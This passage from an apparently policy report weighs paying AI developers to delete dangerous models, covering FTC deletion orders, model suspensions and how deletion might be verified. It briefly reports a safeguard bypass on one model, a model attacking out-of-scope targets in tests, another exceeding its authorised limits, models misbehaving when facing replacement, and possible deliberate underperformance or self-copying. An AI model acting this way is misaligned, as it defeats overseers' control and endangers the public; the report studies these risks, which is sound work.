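The same idea works for some stolen data. The PowerSchool theft included medical notes and a few passwords. A school can make every copy of a stolen password useless by changing it, but it can't change a pupil's medical history. The Klue theft began with a login credential from 2022 that the company no longer needed but hadn't cancelled. Cancelling it would have made it useless to everyone who had it.

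A software fix protects only the computers it is installed on. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret to use it for spying, and somebody stole the agency's code for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency. The thieves published the code in April. In May, when many owners still hadn't installed the fix, the code helped the WannaCry ransomware infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

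For an AI model that can break into networks, the nearest equivalent is to strengthen its likely targets. This is harder than repairing one flaw, because the model can look for others. If it finds 500 flaws in hospital software and the makers repair 495, an attacker can still use the other five. Veeam (2026) describes Anthropic's model Mythos, which finds flaws on its own and can write code to exploit them, and warns that AI is shortening the time available for repairs.

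But defenders can use the model too. Before its holder deletes it, a buyer could pay to run it on widely used software and report the flaws it finds to the makers, though someone might steal the model in the meantime. At $200,000 per engineer, the $3 billion from the earlier example would pay 15,000 engineers for a year to fix the flaws. Unlike deleting one model, these fixes would also help against rival models that find the same flaws.

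Other dangers are harder to fix this way. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply dangerous sequences, but a buyer may find a company that doesn't screen orders. Vaccines take time, and the first widely used ones against Covid-19 arrived about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. If a model is dangerous because it speeds up AI research, defenders have no particular target to strengthen. Restricting access to large numbers of chips might limit what a hidden copy could do, but a few GPUs would be enough to run it.

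Strengthening the targets of attacks may also leave the seller just as tempted to keep a hidden copy. A company would mainly want the copy to help build its next product, and more secure hospital software wouldn't make it less useful for that. The public would still be better off, because the copy could do less damage if it leaked.

### How AI companies differ from extortionists

LockBit's victims couldn't identify the people they were dealing with. The group's leader used the name LockBitSupp until police identified him, months after taking over his systems. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* counts 194 affiliates, of whom 119 negotiated with victims. Any of them might have kept files, and a victim had no practical way to search their computers or sue them.

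An AI company has a known address, bank accounts, auditors, and employees who might report a hidden copy. A buyer can write a contract that allows inspections and sets a large penalty for cheating, and a court can enforce it. The record of ransom payments is therefore weak evidence that a company would cheat. It is much better evidence about what to accept as proof of deletion, since a company's video of a deletion is no better proof than a hacker's.

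The legal advantage has limits. Courts can sometimes punish extortionists too. A Massachusetts student pleaded guilty to the PowerSchool theft in 2025 and received four years in prison, but that couldn't guarantee that nobody else had the data. If an AI company's government wants it to keep a secret copy of the model, a foreign buyer may have no more chance of enforcing the contract than LockBit's victims had. The company would also have more reason to cheat than extortionists do, because a frontier model can be worth billions of dollars.

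## AI models withdrawn, restricted or deleted so far, and who bore the cost

AI companies have deleted, suspended and shelved models several times since 2019, sometimes under government orders and sometimes by choice. There is no report that anyone paid them for it, or that any developer deleted a frontier model because it was dangerous.

### Deletion by order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete algorithms built with data they had collected unlawfully. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, lists five settlements that required deletion. The earliest, in 2019, involved Cambridge Analytica and data from Facebook users. The latest, in December 2023, involved the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and face recognition cameras that allegedly mistook customers for shoplifters.

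The best-documented case is that of Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever and also sold face recognition software to businesses. According to the FTC, the company misled customers about using their photos to improve the software. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete any model it had developed even partly from the app's photos.

To show that it had complied, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, and a fuller report a year later. The FTC could demand more records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to talk, and send staff posing as customers. But the order didn't require anyone outside the company to confirm that it had deleted the files.

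The company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had sent the sworn statements on time. It also said it had closed the app in September 2020, months before the order, and that none of the software it now sold had been trained on the app's photos. Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision* adds that the company said it had already deleted the data and algorithms.

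Mintz concludes, probably correctly, that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, but the evidence is Paravision's own sworn statement. That is better evidence than a hacker's video, because lying in a sworn statement is a crime and an employee could expose the lie. Still, Paravision had a replacement product by then, so it had little reason to keep the old models. A company with a frontier model would have much more to gain from keeping a hidden copy.

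The public can read Paravision's compliance report because a campaign group asked the FTC to publish it. Otherwise, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, people would have had to file freedom of information requests. The buyer of an AI model could make publishing such a report a condition of the contract.

The order also let Everalbum keep anything that a court, a law or a government agency required it to keep, including evidence for a pending lawsuit, as long as it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. A similar exception could cause trouble in a deal that paid an AI developer to delete a model. AI developers face many lawsuits over their training data, so a court might order a company to preserve the weights it had just agreed to delete.

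Everalbum paid no fine. Chopra (2021), then an FTC commissioner, regretted this in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* and explained that the agency could not seek penalties for a first offence of this kind. He still called the order against Everalbum an important correction, because earlier settlements had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved with unlawfully obtained data.

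### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos to a small number of organisations that use it to defend software. The public received Fable, which has more safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests that look dangerous.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that complying meant switching off both models for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

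The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic claims that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. If that is right, the suspension did very little to keep this ability from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and wanted its product back on sale.

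The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The company says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

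This was a suspension followed by tighter limits on what customers could ask. It was not a retirement or a downgrade in the sense used here, because Anthropic kept the weights throughout and the classifier works alongside the model without changing what the model itself can do.

Anthropic's two statements don't mention compensation. The company took on new costs, because it promised the government dedicated staff and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. *The Off Switch*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, points out that any organisation that had built its work around Fable lost the model overnight, with no warning and no recourse.

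The episode also affected OpenAI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

A government with power over a company can therefore stop the sale of a frontier model within hours without paying anything. It is less clear whether the government could force the company to delete the model this way. An export control limits who may receive a technology, and Anthropic could have complied indefinitely while keeping the model. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) also mentions doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to AI models.

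### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI restricted its newest models mainly by its own choice. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber-attacks in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. The version OpenAI began releasing on 3 September refuses advanced cyber requests, though OpenAI plans to loosen the limits for some users.

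Astra still has these abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task unprompted, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). OpenAI can remove the classifiers at any time and at almost no cost, and anyone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

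Later that month, Reuters reported a stronger step in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Dropping the release doesn't delete the model, so OpenAI could still fix it and sell it later.

It isn't surprising that OpenAI did this without being paid. A model that ignores its limits endangers the company that runs it and paying customers, so the expected cost of accidents and lawsuits may exceed the profit. The owner of such a model would accept a low price for it. A model that reliably does whatever its user asks, including breaking into a bank, is much less of a problem for its owner, so a buyer would probably have to pay far more for it.

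### Retired models stay on file

Developers also routinely withdraw old models to free computing power for new ones. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, on 5 January 2026. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, according to its *Model deprecations* page.

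Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests, some Claude models also misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company adds, more speculatively, that models might have interests of their own.

Haggstrom agrees that the case for keeping ordinary models is considerable but thinks Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, especially if a capable model deliberately performs badly, and people often discover new abilities months later. A company could therefore find that a model it has promised to keep can help someone build a biological weapon. Haggstrom also rejects the argument that companies should keep a model's weights to avoid provoking it to misbehave. If they have to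 do that, he argues, they should never have released the model.

One reader replied that Anthropic could move the weights of a dangerous model to a secure site with no network connection. Safety researchers could study the model there until a fixed date, when the company would delete it. Others have compared this to how laboratories keep smallpox samples. Offline storage would make it much harder for a hacker to steal the weights or for the AI to copy itself elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest employee or a government that wanted the model. The deletion date would limit those risks if somebody could enforce it.

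Anthropic could accept money to lock a released model away, but deleting one would break its public promise. The promise doesn't cover models that the company has neither released nor used much.

The cases differ in most respects, but nobody is known to have paid the holder in any of them.

| Case | What the holder gave up | Pressure | How long | Who checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everalbum's face recognition models | The models themselves | FTC order | Permanently | The company, in sworn statements |
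| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customer access | Government export control | 19 days, or 14 for some Mythos users | Government researchers, who tested the safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Public sale of advanced cyber functions | OpenAI's own safety framework | Since September 2026 | OpenAI, with some tests by the UK institute |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned public release | OpenAI's own tests | No end date reported | OpenAI |
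| Claude Opus 3 | Its place in the regular range | Cost of running old models | Since January 2026 | Anthropic |

### What a frontier model might cost

Nobody paid in these cases, so they don't reveal a price, but a buyer could make a rough estimate from a company's revenue. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) gives the company's annualised revenue at the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) gives a similar figure for OpenAI. Both figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They are also yearly rates projected from recent sales, so neither company has necessarily earned that much in any twelve months. Anthropic has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which should eventually produce audited accounts.

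Let R be the company's yearly revenue and s the share that comes from the model. Some customers would switch to the company's other models, so let l be the share of the model's revenue that the company would really lose. Let m be the profit margin on that revenue and T the number of years until the company would have replaced the model anyway. Then

K ≈ R × s × l × m × T

Only R below comes from a news report. The other inputs are guesses, chosen to give a plausible range.

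| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly revenue (R) | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| Share from the model (s) | 20% | 60% |
| Share of that revenue lost (l) | 50% | 80% |
| Profit margin (m) | 40% | 60% |
| Years until replacement (T) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reservation price (K) | $1.3 billion | $18.7 billion |

The $3 billion used in earlier examples is near the bottom of this range. The true figure could be well above the top, because the formula leaves out the company's competitive position. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round. If giving up its best model cost the company a tenth of that value, it would want about $97 billion. At $10 million per life, a purchase at that price would have to save almost 10,000 lives on average, compared with 300 for the $3 billion purchase.

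At the July rate, Anthropic's entire revenue for the 19 days of the Fable suspension would be about $3.4 billion. Its lost sales were probably much smaller, because its other models stayed on sale and Fable had been out for only three days.

Paying a developer to give up some of a model's abilities may be far cheaper than paying it to retire the whole model. OpenAI gave up public sales of Astra's advanced cyber functions without payment, presumably because it expected more trouble than profit from them. But it kept them available to selected users, and would presumably want money to end that access too.

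### When American law requires payment

A company that sells its model voluntarily can negotiate the price. If the US government forces it to give the model up, the company may be owed compensation under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation".

It isn't certain that model weights count as property under the Takings Clause. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that companies protect weights mainly as trade secrets, because copyright requires a human author and weights come out of a mathematical process. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets are property under the clause, in a case about data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to a regulator. An open-weight developer would have a weaker claim because it has already published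 its weights.

Courts treat physical takings differently from regulatory ones. Marien's *TakeTok* explains that the government makes a physical taking when it seizes or destroys property, and a regulatory taking when its rules interfere too much with the owner's rights. Seizing a company's only copy of a model would look like a physical taking, while a ban on running the model would be a regulation. An order to delete the model is harder to classify, because the company would be forced to destroy its own property.

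A court reviewing a regulation first asks whether it removes "all economically beneficial use" of the property. If it does, the government normally owes compensation. If some value remains, the court uses a test from a 1978 case about Penn Central, a railway company. The court weighs how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and what kind of government action it was.

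In the earlier example, retirement would destroy the model's entire $3 billion value, while a downgrade would leave $2 billion, so the company would have a much stronger claim after a forced retirement. But judges disagree about whether the rule on total loss covers anything except land. That question divided the two judges who struck down a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. The tobacco and Monsanto cases were both about disclosing secrets, and there is hardly any precedent for an order to delete one. The FTC settlements don't help, because Everalbum gave up its right to challenge the order in court.

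### The exception for public dangers

The government has some good arguments for not paying. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas ban on making and selling beer, and ruled that banning uses of property that endanger health, morals or safety isn't a taking. Earlier it had allowed a village to stop a fertiliser company from carrying animal waste through its streets. The army owed nothing for property it destroyed in Cuba to stop yellow fever during the Spanish-American War.

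Marien uses these cases to argue that the government could ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, without compensating its owner. TikTok had claimed that a 2024 law forcing its sale was a taking. Marien answers that a foreign company, or an American one that does business abroad, should expect national security rules that might amount to a total ban. His article is a student's proposal for how courts should decide, and he describes the old exceptions as largely forgotten.

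The same reasoning could apply to a dangerous AI model. After June 2026, no American developer can reasonably assume that the government won't interfere with its models. A developer whose own safety framework lists deletion as a last resort would also find it hard to claim that it couldn't have foreseen deletion when it invested. However, the beer case was about using property, so it supports a ban on running a model more strongly than an order to destroy one.

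The government would have trouble treating a model as a public danger after encouraging its sale. When the controls on Fable were lifted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had approved the model to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Gold. A court might ask why the company alone should bear the cost of removing a product that was approved for the public's benefit.

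AI companies have begun to use the Takings Clause. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish general information about their training data, claiming that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI hadn't shown that the required information would reveal any secrets. xAI has appealed. Musser expects more cases as disclosure rules become more detailed.

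In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of the largest AI companies, arguing that they built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* replies that this would plainly be confiscation and would require compensation. The legal blog considers restricting dangerous uses of AI the right approach.

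The Monsanto case also suggests using arbitration to set a price. Pesticide companies that wanted compensation for their data had to go to arbitration before they could sue, and the Supreme Court accepted this. Musser thinks similar arrangements would make courts less likely to strike down an AI law. American courts also generally base compensation on the market value of what the owner has lost, and ignore how badly the government wants the property, so a company selling its model through arbitration would gain nothing by threatening to release it. The company would still have a reason to exaggerate its expected profits, but the arbitrator could demand its accounts.

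### Whether the companies should be paid

The strongest moral objection comes from the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy, which requires whoever causes pollution to pay for preventing it or cleaning it up. On this view, a developer that chose to train a dangerous model in the hope of profit should treat making it safe as a business expense, and taxpayers shouldn't have to cover it.

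Chopra made a similar argument about Everalbum, which had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". That case was easier because the company had allegedly broken the law to build its software. No American law forbids training a model that can break into computer networks, so a developer that does it openly has not cheated anyone. But it has still exposed other people to a risk they didn't agree to, and the polluter-pays principle applies even to factories that operate lawfully.

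A fund that buys dangerous models could also fail the test of additionality by paying for retirements that would have happened anyway. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without payment, but it might have waited for an offer if it had known that such a fund existed.

The best argument for compensating developers is that it would encourage them to look for dangerous abilities in their models and report them. A developer is usually the first to learn what its model can do. If reporting a dangerous ability leads to an uncompensated shutdown, the developer has a reason not to look very hard, or to keep quiet about what it finds. Amazon's report led to the suspension of Fable, and other companies that test each other's models will have noticed. Heavy penalties for concealment would also encourage honesty, and they don't cost taxpayers anything.

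Fairness is some reason to pay companies when the rules change. If a government permits a kind of model for years and then bans it, the companies that followed the old rules suffer a sudden loss for everyone's benefit. Australian gun owners were in roughly this position in 1996. The argument doesn't apply to companies that train a banned model after the announcement, and it is stronger for covering money already invested than for covering all the profits companies hoped to make.

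These objections matter less when the developer is in another country, because the buyer can't give it orders. American officials might think a Chinese company deserves nothing for deleting its model but still decide to pay.

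## Technical analysis: can the deletion of a model be verified?

A buyer can get strong evidence that a particular machine no longer holds a model, but nobody has found a way to show that no copies remain elsewhere. Barnett considers the problem unsolved, and argues that even a country that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince its rivals. Other researchers who study how to verify AI agreements are more hopeful, but mostly about checking how large numbers of chips are used rather than whether a model has been deleted.

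### Uranium and weights compared

| Property | Weapons uranium (HEU) | Model weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After delivery | The seller no longer has it | The seller can keep an identical file |
| Size | About 25 kilograms for a bomb | About 1 terabyte for the largest open models |
| Physical signature | Weak radiation; large plants to produce it | None while stored |
| Accounting | By weight and enrichment | By listing copies, with no total to check against |
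| Copies made in ordinary production | None | Many |
| Cost of remaking | Natural uranium and a great deal of enrichment work | Almost nothing from a copy; a full training run without one |
| Facilities needed for use | A weapons programme | A few GPUs |

Deletion is hard to verify mainly because inspectors can't account for copies of a model the way they account for uranium. An inspector at a uranium plant can measure what goes in and what comes out, and a large enough theft leaves a gap between the two. Copying a file uses up no material, so a company's records look the same whether it has made three copies or four.

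Highly enriched uranium is also hard to find, because it gives off little radiation and shielding can hide most of that. But making it requires an enrichment plant, and testing a bomb shakes the ground. A network of about 300 sensor stations checks for nuclear tests (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). A stored model gives off nothing that could be detected. Running it takes electricity, but a few GPUs use only about as much as several electric heaters.

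A seller who deletes every copy can still train an equally capable model. The new training run would probably be large enough for a monitor to notice at first, but harder to notice each year as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

### Fifty copies

Ordinary training produces many copies of a model. As Barnett explains, developers run many instances of the weights on different hardware and save checkpoints throughout. A company that sells access to the finished model installs it in several data centres. Late checkpoints are nearly as capable as the final model, so deleting them matters almost as much.

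Suppose a company has 50 copies and sets out to destroy them all. Each copy has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are gone is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60 percent. Otherwise at least one copy survives, and its owner can make as many more as they like. To be 99 percent sure that nothing was left, the company would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent for each copy. If it had 500 copies and still managed only 99 percent for each, the chance of destroying them all would be less than 1 percent.

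Destroying 99 percent of a 500-tonne uranium stock leaves 5 tonnes. That is still enough for about 200 bombs by GAO's measure, but nobody can copy those 5 tonnes to get back the original 500.

Real copies aren't independent. A company that forgets a backup system may miss ten copies at once, and one that remembers it will probably destroy all ten. This makes complete destruction more likely than the simple calculation suggests, though never more than 99 percent likely. The calculation also assumes that the company is trying to destroy every copy, but a company could destroy 49 and deliberately keep one.

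### Proving possession and proving absence

The holder of a file can prove fairly easily that they still have it. A computer can reduce any file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes completely if even one digit of the file changes. In a proof of retention, the holder divides the file into many blocks and registers a fingerprint that covers them all. A checker later picks blocks at random, and the holder must produce data that matches the fingerprint. If the holder had lost 1 percent of the blocks, a check of 300 blocks would detect the loss about 95 percent of the time.

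Anthropic could use this method to show that it is keeping its promise to preserve old models. An auditor would first have to confirm that the fingerprint belonged to the real model, since a company could register and preserve a file full of zeros instead.

A buyer who wants a model deleted would need the same check before paying, because a seller could offer a weaker model and keep the dangerous one. The auditor could test the model's abilities, record its fingerprint, and confirm that the file on the machines to be erased has the same fingerprint.

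A proof of retention can't be adapted to prove deletion. It works because the holder has to do something that is possible only with the file. To prove deletion, the holder would have to answer a question that can be answered only without the file. No such question exists, because anyone who has the file can choose not to use it and give any answer that someone without it could give.

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a country can show it has an ability by demonstrating it, but may have to provide large amounts of evidence of various kinds to show that it lacks one. They consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data. They are discussing training data, but weights are just as easy to copy.

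Cryptographers have run into the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove that a company has altered a model to remove the influence of certain data and now uses only the altered version. The method does not cover the physical deletion of the old weights.

But a stored file does take up space, and a model needs chips to run. Both give a checker something to measure.

### Proving that a machine is empty

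A proof of secure erasure requires a machine to fill its memory with data the checker has chosen, which leaves no room for anything else. The checker then asks for the contents of random locations. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three versions for cheap internet-connected devices that might have been infected with malware.

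In the simplest version, the checker sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. In another, the checker sends only a short starting number, and the device calculates the data from it. Each value depends on earlier ones, so the device has to repeat much of the earlier work to produce a value it hasn't stored. The checker asks for some of the values and times the answers. A device that has stored them can look them up almost instantly, while one that deleted some to make room for a hidden file must recalculate them and answers too late.

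A cheating device could also get the answers from another computer. Earlier methods dealt with this by cutting the device off from all communication, for instance by jamming its signals. Bursuc and colleagues prove that their versions work without this isolation, as long as the other computer is so far away that its answers would arrive too late.

These methods vary in how much they can erase. Of the protocols compared in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), one erases the full memory and has a formal security proof, while another needs less computation but erases only a small fraction.

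The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing erasure on AI hardware, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. The team first wiped a small hobbyist computer, including more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory. It then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips could do the calculations. The server's main processor can calculate about 40,900 values in one millisecond. The team arranged the calculation so that recovering any missing value requires calculating at least 65,536 values, so the processor could not finish in time if the checker allowed one millisecond for an answer.

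From these measurements, the team estimates that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 hardware would take about 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. Filling a one-terabyte disk took about an hour and a half, and a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than a day.

A one-terabyte model would take up a fifteenth of that storage. If the machine had dropped a fifteenth of the checker's data to keep the model, 100 random questions would have a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one about the missing data. The test can therefore provide very good evidence about a single machine.

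Equally good evidence is harder to get for a whole data centre. The machines are so close together that one may be able to respond for another within the time limit, and a cheat could move the model file from a machine that hasn't been wiped yet to one that has. The checker therefore has to wipe all the machines at once or physically disconnect them. Network switches also have memory, and the Amodo team is still working out how to wipe it.

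Each machine also has to keep some software running during the wipe, which leaves part of the machine unwiped. The team hopes to get this part below one gibibyte, which is far too small to hold a frontier model. But about 930 such parts would add up to a terabyte, so a large cluster could in principle keep a model in pieces. In practice, the wiping software would fill much of this space.

A buyer who can send people to the site could more simply have them watch workers shred the disks and switch off the power, which clears the working memory. Disks cost very little compared with a $3 billion model. But neither shredding nor a cryptographic proof can rule out a copy on a disk that the company didn't bring out.

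### Keeping the weights inside secure hardware

A company could encrypt the weights, so that they are useless without a secret key, and keep the key inside a secure chip. Destroying the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including any the company had forgotten, so the buyer would not have to find them all.

The buyer would still have to know that the key had been deleted. Erasure software usually reports only success or failure, and users have to trust the report. Hao, Clarke and Zorzo designed a system, described in *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (2014), that lets a user check that a secure chip encrypts data and deletes the key correctly, without seeing the chip's code. They built a working version on a smart card. A model that runs in several data centres would need its key in many chips, and the buyer would have to check each one.

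A larger difficulty is that a model has to be decrypted to run. Some AI chips can do this inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to hide data even from the machine's owner. Newer versions can protect a whole virtual computer instead of a small purpose-built program, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works. The cryptographic alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows which model produced an answer without revealing the model, but the paper notes that this slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

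Current chips probably could not keep the weights from a determined owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that these chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Barnett adds that a developer may try to extract the weights from its own secure hardware, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider. The technology was mainly designed to protect a company's secrets from other people, but here the company itself might try to get round it.

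A slow connection to the outside world would help by slowing down copying. Scher and Thiergart suggest such a limit for a different reason. They would link a group of, say, 128 chips closely to one another but give them only a slow external link, so that the chips can serve customers but not join a larger training run. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to send out, though compressing it would shorten this. The limit wouldn't stop someone from removing a disk, so the site would also need guards and cameras.

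All of these protections have to be in place before the model exists. If the weights have ever been outside the secure hardware in readable form, destroying the key does very little to prove that the model has been deleted.

### Records that start before training

A buyer could learn from records kept during training which models a company has made and where it put them. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a detailed method for this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of its data, the model's design and its starting weights. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate results, while an auditor's device records fingerprints of the traffic between machines. The auditor later picks moments at random, and the developer has to prove that the declared training would have produced exactly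 those results.

The developer couldn't easily invent a history afterwards, because the fingerprints would already be public. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model like Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million.

To answer the auditor's questions, the developer has to store the weights at every step for a while. Each snapshot of that model takes about 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps take 81 terabytes. The developer would then have 100 slightly different copies of the model at any moment, and someone would have to destroy them all later, though the auditor would at least know about them.

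The proposal covers only the main stage of training for one fairly simple type of model. It doesn't yet cover the reinforcement learning that developers use to improve a model's abilities, or the mixture-of-experts designs in several leading open-weight models. The auditor's device also can't monitor traffic inside a machine. Even a complete record would show only how the developer trained the model. It wouldn't rule out that someone had read the weights off the hardware afterwards, which Barnett thinks might be possible even if the developer kept tamper-proof logs throughout.

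A record of everything that enters or leaves the cluster would be more useful for catching a copy on its way out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes such a record, and an unexplained terabyte transfer ought to stand out in it. But the proposal doesn't cover computers that the company hasn't declared.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

Nuclear inspectors have had the same trouble with undeclared sites. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries declare their nuclear material, which international inspectors regularly check. Baker describes how early inspections concentrated on the declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq, for example, came close to building a bomb despite being inspected.

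Governments then strengthened the system by giving inspectors access to more kinds of site, letting them use tips from intelligence agencies, and making it easier for them to visit suspicious places. Baker found no known major failures of the strongest version. But a secret weapons programme is easier to find than a hidden copy of an AI model, because the programme needs buildings, equipment and hundreds of people, while the copy needs only a disk that could be kept anywhere.

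People may therefore be a better source of evidence than sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to learn from them: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

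Suppose each person who knows about a hidden copy has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 10 percent if two people know and about 79 percent if thirty know. Under the earlier honesty condition, the penalty needed to deter a company from keeping a copy worth $2 billion falls from about $20 billion when two people know to about $2.5 billion when thirty do.

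One or two people can hide a disk that holds a copy of a model, but a company would need a team of engineers to build its next product from it. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a copy that the company is using than one that it has only stored. A reward for reporting would help in both cases, and a buyer spending billions could afford a very large reward.

### Monitoring the chips

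A buyer that can't find the file can try to control the machines that could run it. The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025) gives several reasons why chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Large clusters are easy to spot, access to them can be restricted, and inspectors can count the chips and measure what they can do.

Harack and colleagues add that a fixed supply of chips limits what a country can do in secret. If it has 100,000 known chips and can account for the work of 95,000, at most 5,000 of them can be doing forbidden work. Inspectors can reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips without finding the forbidden work itself.

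Inspectors also don't have to check every chip. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026), a working draft on the online forum LessWrong, proposes recording fingerprints of all the traffic in a data centre and later examining a random sample. If inspectors check 3,000 randomly chosen chips and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 0.1 percent of the chips are being used against the rules.

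In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 0.1 percent is 200 chips, and a hidden model needs only a few. But repeating the checks makes detection more likely. Suppose a company secretly runs its model all the time on eight of those chips, and an inspector who checked any of the eight would recognise it. Checking a random 3,000 chips each day would have about an 11 percent chance of catching the model on a given day, and a 97 percent chance over a month. A penalty of little more than $2 billion would then be enough to deter the company from using a copy worth $2 billion in this way.

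A sensible cheater would use chips that the inspectors don't know about. The draft treats hidden data centres as a separate problem with mostly political solutions. Chip smuggling and secret military sites make this problem worse, and Harack and colleagues point out that the best graphics cards for home computers are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. That covers training a frontier model or selling it to millions of people, but not secretly running one on a small scale. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model would require moving even small clusters of chips to monitored sites, and that this may be prohibitively difficult.

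How much this matters depends on what makes the model dangerous. A model that speeds up AI research is probably most dangerous when thousands of instances work at once, which takes a lot of chips. One that can explain how to make a biological weapon might need to answer only a few hundred questions to do harm. Monitoring chips therefore gives far better protection against the first model than the second. A buyer could also buy some of the chips.

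### How soon these methods could be ready

The published estimates range from now to ten years.

| Method | Estimated time | Who gives the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visiting data centres and counting chips | Possible immediately, if the owner allows it | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | Baker and colleagues |
| Monitoring devices attached outside the chips | Perhaps a few months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
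| A secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Proofs that training went as declared | About three years to a proof of concept | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Checking rules on data-centre computing in general | Five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
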